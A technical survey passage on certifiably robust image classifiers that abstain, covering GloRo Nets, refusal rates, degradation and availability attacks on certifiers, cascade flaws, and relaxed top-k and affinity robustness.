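The network may also refuse because its Lipschitz bound is too large. If the one-number classifier used a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of the true value of 1, it would answer only inputs below −1 or above 1. It would refuse 0.8, although no change smaller than 0.8 can alter the prediction.

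Attacks can show that some refusals were necessary. If PGD finds an adversarial example within ε of a correctly classified image, no sound certificate exists for that image. The table splits the correctly classified images that the 2021 GloRo Nets refused by whether PGD succeeded on them.

| Data set | Correctly classified but refused | PGD found an adversarial example | PGD found none |
|---|---|---|---|
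| MNIST (ε = 1.58) | 34.2% | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 36/255) | 18.6% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ε = 36/255) | 13.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% |

The last column contains the refusals that a tighter bound might remove, along with any images on which a stronger attack would have succeeded. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD found adversarial examples for only about a quarter of the images that the network refused but would have classified correctly.

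### A certified answer can be wrong

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a certified answer can be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require having the true label when the network makes its prediction, and that no current method comes close to this.

Global robustness makes a certified mistake harder to detect. If a GloRo Net with radius ε gives a wrong answer at x, its underlying network makes the same mistake at every point within ε. The GloRo Net cannot give a different class anywhere within 2ε of x, so at every point in that larger ball it either repeats the wrong answer or refuses. Taking more photographs of the same object would therefore not expose the error if they all fell within that ball.

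### What clean accuracy and VRA leave out

A user of a GloRo Net would want to know how often it refuses and how often it is right when it answers. The result tables of Leino and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues omit both figures. They list clean accuracy, which ignores refusals, and VRA, which does not separate refusals from mistakes.

Each test image belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the underlying prediction is correct and whether the network certifies it. Subtracting VRA from clean accuracy gives the share of images where the prediction is correct but the network refuses. For the 2023 LiResNet on ImageNet, that is 45.6 − 35.0 = 10.6% of all images. The underlying prediction is wrong on 54.4% of images, and the published figures don't show how many of those the network refuses.

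They do allow upper and lower limits on the refusal rate and on the accuracy of the answers. If the network refused every image it misclassified, it would refuse 65.0% of the images and all its answers would be correct. If it certified every mistake, it would refuse 10.6% of the images and 39.1% of its answers would be correct (35.0 out of every 89.4). The table gives these limits for several networks, including the largest LipNeXt with an abstain class added.

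| Network | Clean accuracy | VRA | Share of images refused | Accuracy among answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net 2021, MNIST, ε = 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% to 37.2% | at least 95.4% |
| GloRo Net 2021, CIFAR-10, ε = 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% to 41.6% | at least 71.7% |
| LiResNet 2023, ImageNet, ε = 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 10.6% to 65.0% | at least 39.1% |
| LipNeXt 2026, ImageNet, ε = 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% to 58.8% | at least 48.9% |
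| LipNeXt 2026, ImageNet, ε = 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6% to 77.6% | at least 27.5% |

On MNIST the limits are close together because the network makes few mistakes, but on ImageNet they are too far apart to be of much use.

Refusing raises accuracy on the answered images only if the network refuses a larger share of its wrong predictions than of its correct ones. The LiResNet refuses 23% of its correct predictions. If it also refused 23% of its wrong ones, accuracy on the answered images would be 45.6%, the same as clean accuracy. If it refused half of its wrong predictions, accuracy on the answered images would be 56%. To reach 90%, it would have to refuse about 93% of its wrong predictions.

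Wrong predictions probably have smaller margins on average, which would put the true figure above 45.6%. But training with GloRo-TRADES works against this, because it also makes wrong predictions on the training images more robust.

The evaluation program would need one more count, the number of images the network answers, to measure accuracy on those images. This count would also give the share of images the network refuses.

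### Reject classes learned from data

Other networks have an abstain class with its own weights, learned in the same way as those of the ordinary classes. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained such a network and proved guarantees for it in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*. They concluded that detectors need verifiable performance because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier ones, even though detecting an attack seems easier than classifying the attacked image correctly.

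Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022). For a clean image with true label y, the network passes against a wrong class k if, at every point within ε of the image, the logit of either y or the abstain class is at least as high as that of k. A perturbed image with logits of 1.5 for y, 2.0 for k and 2.5 for the abstain class meets the condition, although an ordinary classifier would misclassify it.

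Checking every point directly is infeasible, so the verifier uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take and computes a corresponding range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the condition holds for all values in the final ranges, it holds for every perturbed image.

The training loss has three parts. The first is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the second is the worst-case loss over perturbed images, computed without the abstain class. The third teaches the network to abstain. It takes the lower of the losses for predicting the true label and for abstaining at each perturbed image, then the highest of these values over the ball. Abstaining on a perturbed image therefore counts as a success, whereas in GloRo training ⊥ is never a correct output.

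A GloRo Net's answer is a certificate for the image it was given, whereas an answer from a network with a learned abstain class is not. The condition for a learned abstain class refers to the true label, which is known only for test images. To certify an answer on a new image, a program would have to use the predicted class in place of the label and run the verifier on that image. A learned abstain class can also have the highest score anywhere in the input space, even where the margin between the ordinary classes is large.

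Baharlouei and colleagues treat any abstain output as a sign that the image is adversarial. Training pushes the abstain class towards that meaning, but the network can also abstain on clean images, which counts as an error. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel, the network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a clean error of 4.74%, compared with 2.27% for a network trained with interval bounds and no abstain class. PGD attacks succeeded on 4.15% of images against the abstaining network and 6.68% against the other.

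Baharlouei's group extended the method to several abstain classes, because one class may not capture every kind of adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, a small network improved as the number of abstain classes rose from one to four. With ten it did worse than with one, because several classes detected the same images. Adding a penalty for unused abstain classes fixed this. The paper reports that verified accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST compared with a single abstain class.

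All of these networks lose some accuracy on clean inputs. Al Makdah and colleagues prove for their two-class problem that abstaining can make a classifier more robust only if it also worsens the classifier's performance on clean inputs, however the classifier chooses its abstain region.

### Detection is worth a factor of two

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) measures how much an abstain option can help. Tramèr calls a classifier that can reject inputs a detector. A detector is robust at a clean image, at distance ε, if it classifies the image correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every perturbed version within ε. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error.

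One of his theorems turns any detector robust at ε into an ordinary classifier robust at ε/2, with the same or a lower error rate. The classifier takes a possibly perturbed input x̂ and works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector does not reject, and return the class it gives there.
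3. If no such input exists, return a random class.

Suppose the detector is robust at the clean image x, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. If the detector gives x̂ a class, that class is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, where any class the detector gives is correct.

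The one-number network is a robust detector at distance 1. If an attacker moves 0.9 to 0.4, the network refuses, and the search covers inputs from −0.1 to 0.9. The network answers only those above 0.5, so the classifier returns "positive".

For a deep network the search is a hard optimisation problem, so the construction is not a practical classifier. A GloRo Net does not need the search, because if x̂ is within the certified radius of an input the network answers, the underlying prediction at x̂ is the class the search would return.

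In his converse theorem, Tramèr builds a detector from a classifier by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an input with a different prediction. If the classifier is robust at ε/2, the detector is robust at ε, by the same midpoint argument as in Theorem 2. Tramèr states this for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, which the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms both provide. He notes that a certified classifier approximates this detector efficiently, although it may reject more inputs because it cannot certify every robust one.

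A GloRo Net is a detector of this kind. Its VRA at radius ε is therefore also a lower bound on its accuracy at radius 2ε, if refusals of perturbed images count as successes. With an abstain class, the largest LipNeXt, which has a VRA of 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, would have an accuracy of at least 22.4% at radius 2 under this more lenient rule. As a detector, however, the 2023 LiResNet has a clean accuracy of 35.0% instead of 45.6%, because its refusals of clean images count as errors.

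Published results for certified networks are consistent with the factor of two. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The best certified classifier that Tramèr compared it with reached 39% and 33% at half those radii, 4/255 and 8/255. Tramèr cautions that the theorems mean less for certified networks, since extra computation alone could produce better certificates. Still, the close match suggests that the learned abstain class added little to what a certified classifier already implies.

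For detectors without proofs, the theorem serves as a plausibility check. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 had claimed results that would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 perturbations of size 2.9. This would imply that a classifier exists with 75% accuracy against perturbations of size 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

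## Forced refusals and fallback models

Tramèr's definition counts the refusal of a perturbed image as a success for the defender, even if the attacker only wanted to stop the network from answering. A certificate does not prevent these forced refusals, because it covers only the underlying prediction.

### Pushing an input into the refused strip

The one-number classifier refuses every input from −0.5 to 0.5. An attacker who can change an input by up to 0.5 can move 0.8 to 0.3, which the classifier refuses. The same attacker can move 1.1 no lower than 0.6, which the classifier still labels "positive".

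Forcing a refusal takes a smaller change than forcing an error. Changing an input of 0.8 by 0.3 is enough to get it refused, but getting it certified as "negative" takes a change of more than 1.3. For any GloRo Net, an input with safe radius r keeps its answer under every change smaller than r − ε.

Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, call this a degradation attack. The attacker can change an input by up to ε, the same limit that the certificate assumes. The attacker cannot change how the network classifies an input, but can make it reject inputs that it would otherwise classify correctly. Their experiments show that such attacks work against the leading certified defences of the time.

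They also argue that every defence based on checking local robustness is over-cautious, even if the check is exact. Suppose every real input to the one-number classifier is either at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. If an attacker moves 0.8 to 0.3, the prediction is still "positive". This prediction is safe, because the only real input within 0.5 of 0.3 is 0.8, which is also positive. But an exact check fails at 0.3, because the prediction changes at 0, which is within 0.5. The check covers every point within 0.5 of the input, including points where no real input lies.

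An attacker who knows a GloRo Net's weights can try to force a refusal with standard PGD. The abstain logit, y_⊥, is a formula in the other logits, so the attacker can run PGD on the gap between y_⊥ and the highest of them.

### Twice the margin

A larger margin rules out forced refusals. Suppose that at x the predicted class j leads every rival i by more than 2εK_ij. At any x′ within ε of x, each lead has shrunk by at most εK_ij, so

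f_j(x′) − f_i(x′) > 2εK_ij − εK_ij = εK_ij.

This is exactly the condition under which the GloRo Net answers j at x′, so an attacker limited to ε cannot change the answer or force the network to abstain. The condition holds whenever the same network answers at x with 2ε in place of ε in the formula for y_⊥, so testing it takes no new code.

The condition is mainly useful for evaluation, because an operator can't tell whether a received image is x or x′. On a test set, VRA at 2ε is a lower bound on the share of images that a network running at ε answers correctly after any perturbation up to ε.

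The argument relies on the Lipschitz constants being global. If a network is locally robust at x with radius 2ε, it is also locally robust with radius ε at every x′ within ε of x, so an exact check would pass at x′ too. But a verifier that computes a separate bound for each input may get a looser one at x′ and refuse. A GloRo Net avoids this by using the same constants for every input.

Guaranteed answers also require the data to be further apart. By the lemma behind Theorem 3, two inputs with different predictions that are both locally robust at 2ε must be more than 4ε apart. For ε = 36/255 this distance is 0.56, which is small for photographs. For the larger MNIST radius, ε = 1.58, it is 6.32. About 5% of the MNIST images that Huster and colleagues measured had an image of another class less than 4.06 away, and no network can guarantee correct answers for both images in such a pair at this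 radius.

Published VRAs at doubled radii give an idea of how much accuracy is lost. Hu and colleagues trained a separate CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-10 for each radius in the table.

| ε for the attacker and the check | Correct answers on unaltered images (VRA at ε) | Correct answers guaranteed under attack (VRA at 2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.2% | 35.1% |

The two figures in each row come from different networks, trained for different radii. A designer who wants guaranteed answers at 0.25 would use the network trained for 0.5 and run it with ε = 0.25. The loss from the guarantee is about 17 points in both rows.

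Training affects how many predictions lose certification when the radius doubles. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, measured certificates on MNIST against changes of up to a fixed size per pixel, using linear bounds on the logits instead of Lipschitz constants. Doubling the radius from 0.02 to 0.04 cut the share of certified predictions from 87.5% to 18.9% with ordinary training, but only from 97.3% to 95.7% with training designed for certification. The EMMA schedule raises the training radius to 2ε, so LiResNets are trained for the margin that guaranteed answers need, though Hu and colleagues did not choose it for that purpose.

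The 2εK condition is sufficient but not necessary, because few networks are as steep near real images as their global bound allows. The 2021 CIFAR-10 network had a bound of 15.8, so at ε = 36/255 it answers when the margin exceeds 2.23, while the condition requires 4.46. The steepest change the search found around test images averaged 3.7 per unit. At that rate an attacker could reduce the margin by only about 0.5, and so could force refusals only on images with margins between 2.23 and about 2.75. The search gives lower bounds on steepness, so the real range may be wider. A loose bound therefore makes the network refuse more unaltered images, but an attacker can turn fewer of the remaining answers into refusals.

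### Certifying without refusing

An attacker can force refusals only if the deployed system can refuse. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) distinguish two uses of a certificate in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* In post-training certification, developers measure VRA on a test set and then deploy the ordinary classifier, which always answers. In inference-time certification, the deployed system checks each input and returns ⊥ if the check fails, as a GloRo Net does.

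VRA at ε is a lower bound on the always-answering classifier's accuracy under any attack limited to ε. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of a real input. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.25, the always-answering network is thus right on at least 69.5% of images under attack, compared with a guarantee of 52.2% for a network that can refuse.

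But the 69.5% is an average. The always-answering network may be wrong on the other 30.5%, and it doesn't flag those answers. Inference-time certification gives a guarantee for each answer. Mangal and colleagues state this as a theorem that if the network answers and the attacker stayed within ε, the input is not an adversarial example.

Lorenz and colleagues raise another objection to relying on the average. A VRA measured on a test set holds in deployment only if the inputs come from the same distribution, and an attacker can change the input distribution.

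As a compromise, a system using a GloRo Net can return the underlying prediction and flag it as uncertified. When the attacker moves 0.8 to 0.3, the user then sees "positive, uncertified" instead of nothing. For every input with a safe radius above ε, the underlying prediction stays the same, so a degradation attack removes only the certificate. However, the user can't distinguish these cases from those where the attacker has changed the underlying prediction.

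### After the refusal

A system that acts on the network's output needs a fallback rule for when the network returns ⊥. Lorenz and colleagues divide these rules into those that give up some accuracy to keep producing an output and those that give up some availability to keep the output reliable.

A simpler and more robust model, hand-written rules and a constant default all belong to the first group. If the network refuses a share a of inputs, the average quality of the whole system is

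u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback.

Suppose the network is right on 90% of the inputs it answers, and a default answer is right on 10% of the inputs it refuses. If the network refuses 20% of inputs, the system is right 74% of the time. If an attack raises the refusal rate to 90%, the system is right only 18% of the time.

The other group includes stopping, asking a person, and running a more precise verifier. These options take time or money, and the average cost per input is

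c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

The fallback adds to the time the model takes, because the model always runs first. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If a reviewer needs five seconds per image and the system receives 10,000 images a day, a refusal rate of 20% means about 2.8 hours of review. A rate of 90% means 12.5 hours, more than one person can do in a working day.

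Two examples in their paper show how an attacker could exploit this. A car that can't certify its reading of a traffic sign hands control to the driver, so a sticker on the sign could switch off self-driving for every car that passes. An app store sends programs that its malware detector can't certify to human reviewers. An attacker who plants the right snippet of code in a widely used library could flood the reviewers and delay updates for everyone.

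In their own attack, the attacker adds a small number of images to the training data, each with a white 4 × 4 patch in the corner as a trigger and a random label. The network can't learn a stable answer for images with the patch, so its margins there are small. With 1% of such images added to MNIST and training designed for certification, the share of certified predictions on images with the patch fell from 97.2% to 33.8% at a radius of 0.02 per pixel. It stayed at 97.2% on images without the patch, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the attack.

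At a radius of 0.05, the same attack only reduced the share of certified predictions on patched images from 94.8% to 93.6%. But the mean accuracy on patched images over the five radii tested was 8.8%, so most of those certified predictions must have been wrong.

The 2ε condition does not protect against this attack. In a black corner of an MNIST image, the patch changes the input by an ℓ2 distance of 4, far beyond any usual radius. Lorenz and colleagues did not test networks certified with global Lipschitz constants, but a GloRo Net would also refuse if its margins were small.

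### Passing the input to another model

Another fallback is a cascade, in which several certified networks are trained and tried in order. The cascade returns the first prediction that a network can certify, along with its certificate. If no network can certify its prediction, the cascade returns the last network's prediction without a certificate. More inputs get a certified answer this way, and the measured VRA rises.

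*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade's certificates can be false even if every network's own certificates are sound. This can happen with two classifiers that each take a single number as input. M₀ has its decision boundary at 0, as before. M₂ is the same function shifted right by 2, so it predicts "negative" below 2 and "positive" above. Both use ε = 0.5, and the cascade tries M₀ first.

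| x | M₀ | M₂ | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | negative | negative | negative |
| 0.4 | ⊥ | negative | negative |
| 0.6 | positive | negative | positive |
| 1.7 | positive | ⊥ | positive |

At 0.4, M₀ refuses and M₂ certifies "negative" with a safe radius of 1.6. At 0.6, M₀ certifies "positive". Both certificates are correct for their own networks, but the cascade gives opposite certified answers to inputs 0.2 apart. The inputs can be arbitrarily close, since M₀ refuses at 0.5 and answers just above it. This happens because each certificate guarantees only that one network's prediction is stable, and a small change to the input can change which network answers.

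To test whether this matters in practice, Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack called CasA. It looks for a point within ε where every earlier network in the cascade refuses and a later one certifies a different class. Forcing the earlier networks to refuse is a degradation attack. They ran CasA on 15 cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. The table shows five of these cascades.

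| Data set | Norm and ε | Best single network (VRA) | Cascade (claimed VRA) | Cascade (accuracy under CasA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 57.2% |

In the worst case, CasA found an adversarial example for 88.9% of the images that the cascade classified correctly and marked as certified. The false VRAs also distort comparisons between methods. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, the cascade's claimed VRA of 75.6% is well above the GloRo Net's 62.8%, but its true VRA can't exceed 43.5%.

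The paper states that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the VRA of the best single network, but its results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the cascades' accuracy under attack stayed above the best single network's VRA, although a stronger attack might change that.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, a 2023 thesis, reaches a more favourable result for cascades because it bounds a different quantity, the probability that a randomly drawn clean input has a perturbed version that the cascade gets wrong. If the cascade has enough classifiers and they are accurate enough, the bound falls below any chosen target. The guarantee is about the average over inputs, like VRA without refusals, and it does not make the certificate on an individual answer valid.

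### Combinations that keep the guarantee

The simplest safe fallback is a slower, exact check of the same network, because both certificates then apply to the same classifier. This recovers answers refused only because the bound was loose, but it does not stop degradation attacks.

Mangal and colleagues propose combining different networks by weighted voting. Each network has a fixed share of the votes, and the class with the most votes wins. The system certifies that class only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. The rule is sound because only the uncertified networks can change their predictions within the ball, and in the worst case they all switch to the same rival. With equal votes, M₀ and M₂ together refuse both 0.4 and 0.6.

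A voting ensemble can in principle certify more images than any one of its members. Suppose three networks each classify and certify 50 of 100 images correctly, and exactly two of them succeed on each of 75 images. The vote then has a VRA of 75%. Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to obtain on realistic data, because the networks have to differ enough to cover different images but overlap enough to form majorities.

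A cascade is also safe if it answers only when all its networks predict the same class, counting the underlying predictions of those that refuse. Suppose all of them predict class c at x, and one of them certifies class c′ at a point x′ within ε. Its certificate covers x, so it must also predict c′ at x, which means c′ = c. CasA uses this fact to save time by not trying to make a network certify another class if that network already agrees with the cascade at x. The cascade must also drop the last network's uncertified default, because the argument relies on a certificate at x′. With this rule, M₀ and M₂ answer "negative" at −0.2, where the vote would refuse, but they refuse everything from 0 to 2.

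A system that passes refused inputs to a network without certificates loses its guarantee altogether. An attacker can fool the second network with an ordinary adversarial example, provided the same perturbation also makes the first network refuse.

### When a refusal is the harm

Defenders of abstaining networks can reply that a visible refusal is safer than a silent error, because the system can detect that it has no certified answer and do something else. This reply is strongest where doing nothing does little harm. For example, an authentication system that can't verify a face refuses access, and the user types a password. An attacker who forces such refusals inconveniences users but doesn't get in.

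It is weaker when the people or machines that take over have limited capacity. In the store example, each refused app gets a careful review, but the reviews take time that other apps need. The defender can reduce this problem by requiring guaranteed answers on ordinary inputs, which lowers VRA, as described above, or by limiting how many refusals one source can generate.

A network's refusal can cause harm when a decision is urgent. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that an autonomous vehicle might stop when its obstacle detection fails, but an unexpected stop on a motorway is also dangerous. Handing control to the driver helps only if the driver has time to react.

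Abstaining gives no protection if the default after ⊥ is what the attacker wanted. If a malware scanner lets through every file it can't certify, an attacker only has to push malware close to a decision boundary, which takes a smaller change than getting it classified as harmless. A scanner that blocks those files avoids this problem, but an attacker can then make it block legitimate software.

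## Refusing less often: certified top-k answers and groups of related classes

A GloRo Net can also refuse less often if it is allowed to answer with more than one class. This matters most when there are many classes. In the ImageNet subset experiment by Hu and colleagues, adding classes lowered a GloRo Net's accuracy about three times as much as an ordinary network's. More classes are not necessarily harder to tell apart, since the best ordinary networks have accuracies in the high 90s on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

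Hu and colleagues mention robust top-k accuracy as an alternative objective for photographs that show several objects, but they did not test it. Top-k accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the k classes with the highest logits. Leino and Fredrikson had already developed a certified version in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021).

### Letting the network choose the size of the set

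Fᵏ(x) is the set of the k classes with the highest logits at x. The obvious way to make top-k accuracy robust is to require Fᵏ to stay the same everywhere within ε of x. Leino and Fredrikson call this top-k robustness and point out that it does not relax local robustness. For example, if the three highest logits are 4.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the top class is far ahead, but a tiny perturbation can swap the second and third. The network is locally robust at this input but not top-2 robust.

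Relaxed top-K robustness, or RTK robustness, lets k vary between inputs. A network is RTK robust at x if, for some k from 1 to K, the set Fᵏ of its top k classes is the same at every point within ε. (Here K is a count, while the margin Lipschitz constants have subscripts, as in K_ij.) RT1 robustness is ordinary local robustness, and raising K can only add to the inputs that count as robust. K has to be smaller than the number of classes, because the set of all classes never changes and every input would otherwise count as robust.

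The printed definition is slightly weaker because it lets k depend on the perturbed input. One perturbation might then change only F¹ and another only F², so neither is safe to report. The construction below proves the stronger version, which uses one k for the whole ball.

### The rebuilt abstain logit

For a set of size k to be stable, every class in it must stay ahead of every class outside it. The smallest lead, after subtracting the most that a perturbation could take away, is

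mᵏ(x) = min over j in Fᵏ(x) and i outside it of [ f_j(x) − f_i(x) − εK_ij ].

The network computes this for each k up to K and keeps the best value:

m(x) = max over k ≤ K of mᵏ(x).

The new abstain logit is the highest ordinary logit minus m(x). With K = 1 this is the ordinary abstain logit.

If ⊥ does not win, m(x) is positive, so mᵏ(x) is positive for at least one k. For that k, each class j in the top k leads every class i outside it by more than εK_ij. As in the ordinary proof, a perturbation of size at most ε cannot close that gap, so the same k classes have the highest logits throughout the ball.

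Like the ordinary check, this one needs only the logits and the margin constants. With 1,000 classes and K = 5, it compares about 15,000 pairs instead of 999, which is still very little computation next to a forward pass. The extra output shows only that some set is stable. To tell the user which one, the program has to report the sets for which mᵏ is positive.

### An image with a road and a river

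Suppose a network with four classes gives a satellite image the logits 4.0 for highway, 3.4 for river, 1.5 for pasture and 0.5 for forest. Every margin constant is 2.5 and ε is 0.5, so one logit's lead over another has to exceed 1.25 to be safe.

| k | Set | Smallest lead over a class outside | mᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | highway | 0.6 | −0.65 |
| 2 | highway, river | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | highway, river, pasture | 1.0 | −0.25 |

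An ordinary GloRo Net has an abstain logit of 3.4 + 1.25 = 4.65, so it abstains. With K = 3, m(x) is 0.65 and the abstain logit is 3.35, so the relaxed network outputs "highway or river". This pair is certified up to a radius of 1.9/2.5 = 0.76. At ε = 0.8, all three values of mᵏ are negative, so the relaxed network also abstains.

### Groups of classes that may be confused

RTK robustness allows any set of classes, however unrelated. Leino and Fredrikson's affinity robustness allows a stable set only if all its classes belong to the same group, and the designer lists the groups in advance. Groups may overlap, and every class belongs to at least one.

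In their *Supplementary Material*, Leino and Fredrikson restrict the maximum that defines m(x) to those k for which Fᵏ(x) is contained in a group, and they set K to the size of the largest group. The rest of the proof is the same.

In the example, the groups {highway, river} and {pasture, forest} allow the two-class answer. If the groups were {highway, pasture} and {river, forest} instead, neither would contain the two-class set, so only k = 1 would remain and the network would refuse as before. If every group has a single class, affinity robustness is the same as local robustness.

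One use is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses among five instructions from "hard left" to "hard right". Leino and Fredrikson made each pair of neighbouring instructions a group. An attacker might then change "left" to "hard left" or "clear of conflict" (fly straight on), but not to "right". They had no access to the real data, so they trained on random inputs labelled by a public ACAS Xu network. At ε = 0.01 the network refused 19.5% of inputs and had a VRA of 74.9%. An earlier formal method took 7.6 hours on average to certify one point for this property and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of points. It searched for the largest safe radius, so the refusal rates are not directly comparable, but the GloRo Net is clearly faster.

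### Results on three data sets

The main experiments used small convolutional networks at ε = 0.141, the usual 36/255. Leino and Fredrikson tested them on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-use classes. Each EuroSAT image is 64 × 64 pixels and has one label, though it may show a road, a field and a river together.

A relaxed VRA counts an image if the network certifies a set that contains the true label. The last column is the relaxed VRA divided by the share of images the network answered.

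| Data set | Property | VRA under that property | Refused | Answers that contain the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Local robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% | 94% |
| EuroSAT | RT3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river and two crop classes | 81.9% | 15.1% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local robustness | 28.1% | 64.0% | 78% |
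| CIFAR-100 | RT5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Local robustness | 21.0% | 63.9% | 58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | RT5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 50% |

The relaxed properties raise VRA by 4 to 16 points. The gain on Tiny-ImageNet is 6.7 points, or 5.3 if measured against the 22.4% that Leino and colleagues list for the ordinary network. That gain is also less useful than it looks, because with the RT5 network the share of images answered rises by 19 points, but the share of answers that contain the true label falls from 58% to 50%.

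Refusing filters out mistakes in ordinary GloRo Nets, at least on CIFAR-100. The standard network is right on 47.3% of all images and on 78% of those it answers. It refuses about 41% of the images it would classify correctly and 85% of those it would get wrong.

VRAs of different properties measure different things. If the network certifies sets of several sizes for one image, RTK VRA uses the largest, so an image whose certified top class is wrong still counts as a success if that set contains the label. On EuroSAT, 56% of the certified images had certificates for more than one size, as did 24% on CIFAR-100.

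### What the relaxed networks returned

About 80% of the images that the RT5 network certified on both EuroSAT and CIFAR-100 had a top-1 certificate, which is the ordinary guarantee for a single class. On CIFAR-100 this is about 35% of all test images, compared with the 36% that the standard network answered, so the RT5 network's extra answers were larger sets. The RT5 network also certified a single class for 5% of the images that the standard network refused. Leino and Fredrikson take this as a sign that the relaxed objective makes robust boundaries easier to learn.

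On EuroSAT, the standard network refused 39% of the highway images, and the RT3 network certified 72% of those. The sets it returned usually make sense. A road through fields got "highway" with "annual crop", and a road beside houses got "highway" with "residential buildings". Many river images got a set that included "highway", and rivers and highways can look almost the same at this resolution.

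This suggested the affinity groups for EuroSAT. Letting any class share a set with highway and river raised VRA by 4.9 points. Letting the two crop classes share a set as well brought the total gain to 7.0 points, nearly half of the RT3 network's 15.9. A few understandable confusions between classes therefore account for much of the difficulty.

CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. Leino and Fredrikson report that 78% of the RT5 network's certified sets lay within one superclass, although training never used the superclasses. But a set with one class always lies within one superclass, and at least 56% of the certified images had only a top-1 certificate. If the 78% refers to each image's largest set, at most about half of the sets with several classes lay within one superclass. Half would still be far above chance, since two classes drawn at random share a superclass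 about 4% of the time.

A random sample of these larger sets includes {maple tree, oak tree, willow tree, pine tree} and {lion, leopard}, but also {skyscraper, dolphin} and {keyboard, snake}. Training with superclass groups rules out sets of unrelated classes like the last two. The affinity network certified 34% of the images for which the RT5 network's set did not fit a superclass, and its refusal rate was only 3.7 points higher than the RT5 network's.

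### What the user gains and loses

An answer of "highway or river" guarantees that no perturbation within ε can bring a third class into the top two, but it does not guarantee their order. In the example, river might overtake highway at a distance of 0.24, so a program that acts only on the top class is not protected against this. The true class may also be neither of the two, just as an ordinary certified answer can be wrong.

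If a relaxed network answers at two inputs no more than 2ε apart, both certified sets are sets of top classes at the midpoint between the inputs, by the same argument as in the proof of global robustness. The smaller set must therefore be contained in the larger one. For example, "highway" can become "highway or river" within that distance, but not "river" alone. A strip wider than 2ε still separates the region where the network answers only "highway" from the region where it answers only "river", but the network can answer with both classes in that strip instead of refusing.

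An attacker can exploit this strip too, by turning a single-class answer into a pair. The pair is still informative for a land-use map, but for an aircraft, "left or clear of conflict" lets the attacker influence whether it turns at all. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends on how well the designer decides which confusions are harmless.

### Results at ImageNet scale

There seems to be no published ImageNet result for RTK or affinity robustness. Leino and Fredrikson tested on datasets with at most 200 classes. Checking a trained network such as LipNeXt would take little compute, because the check needs only its logits and its last layer's weights. The result might understate what relaxation can do, since the EMMA loss pushes every wrong class away from the label, including related classes. A relaxed version of the loss would have to stop pushing some of them away.

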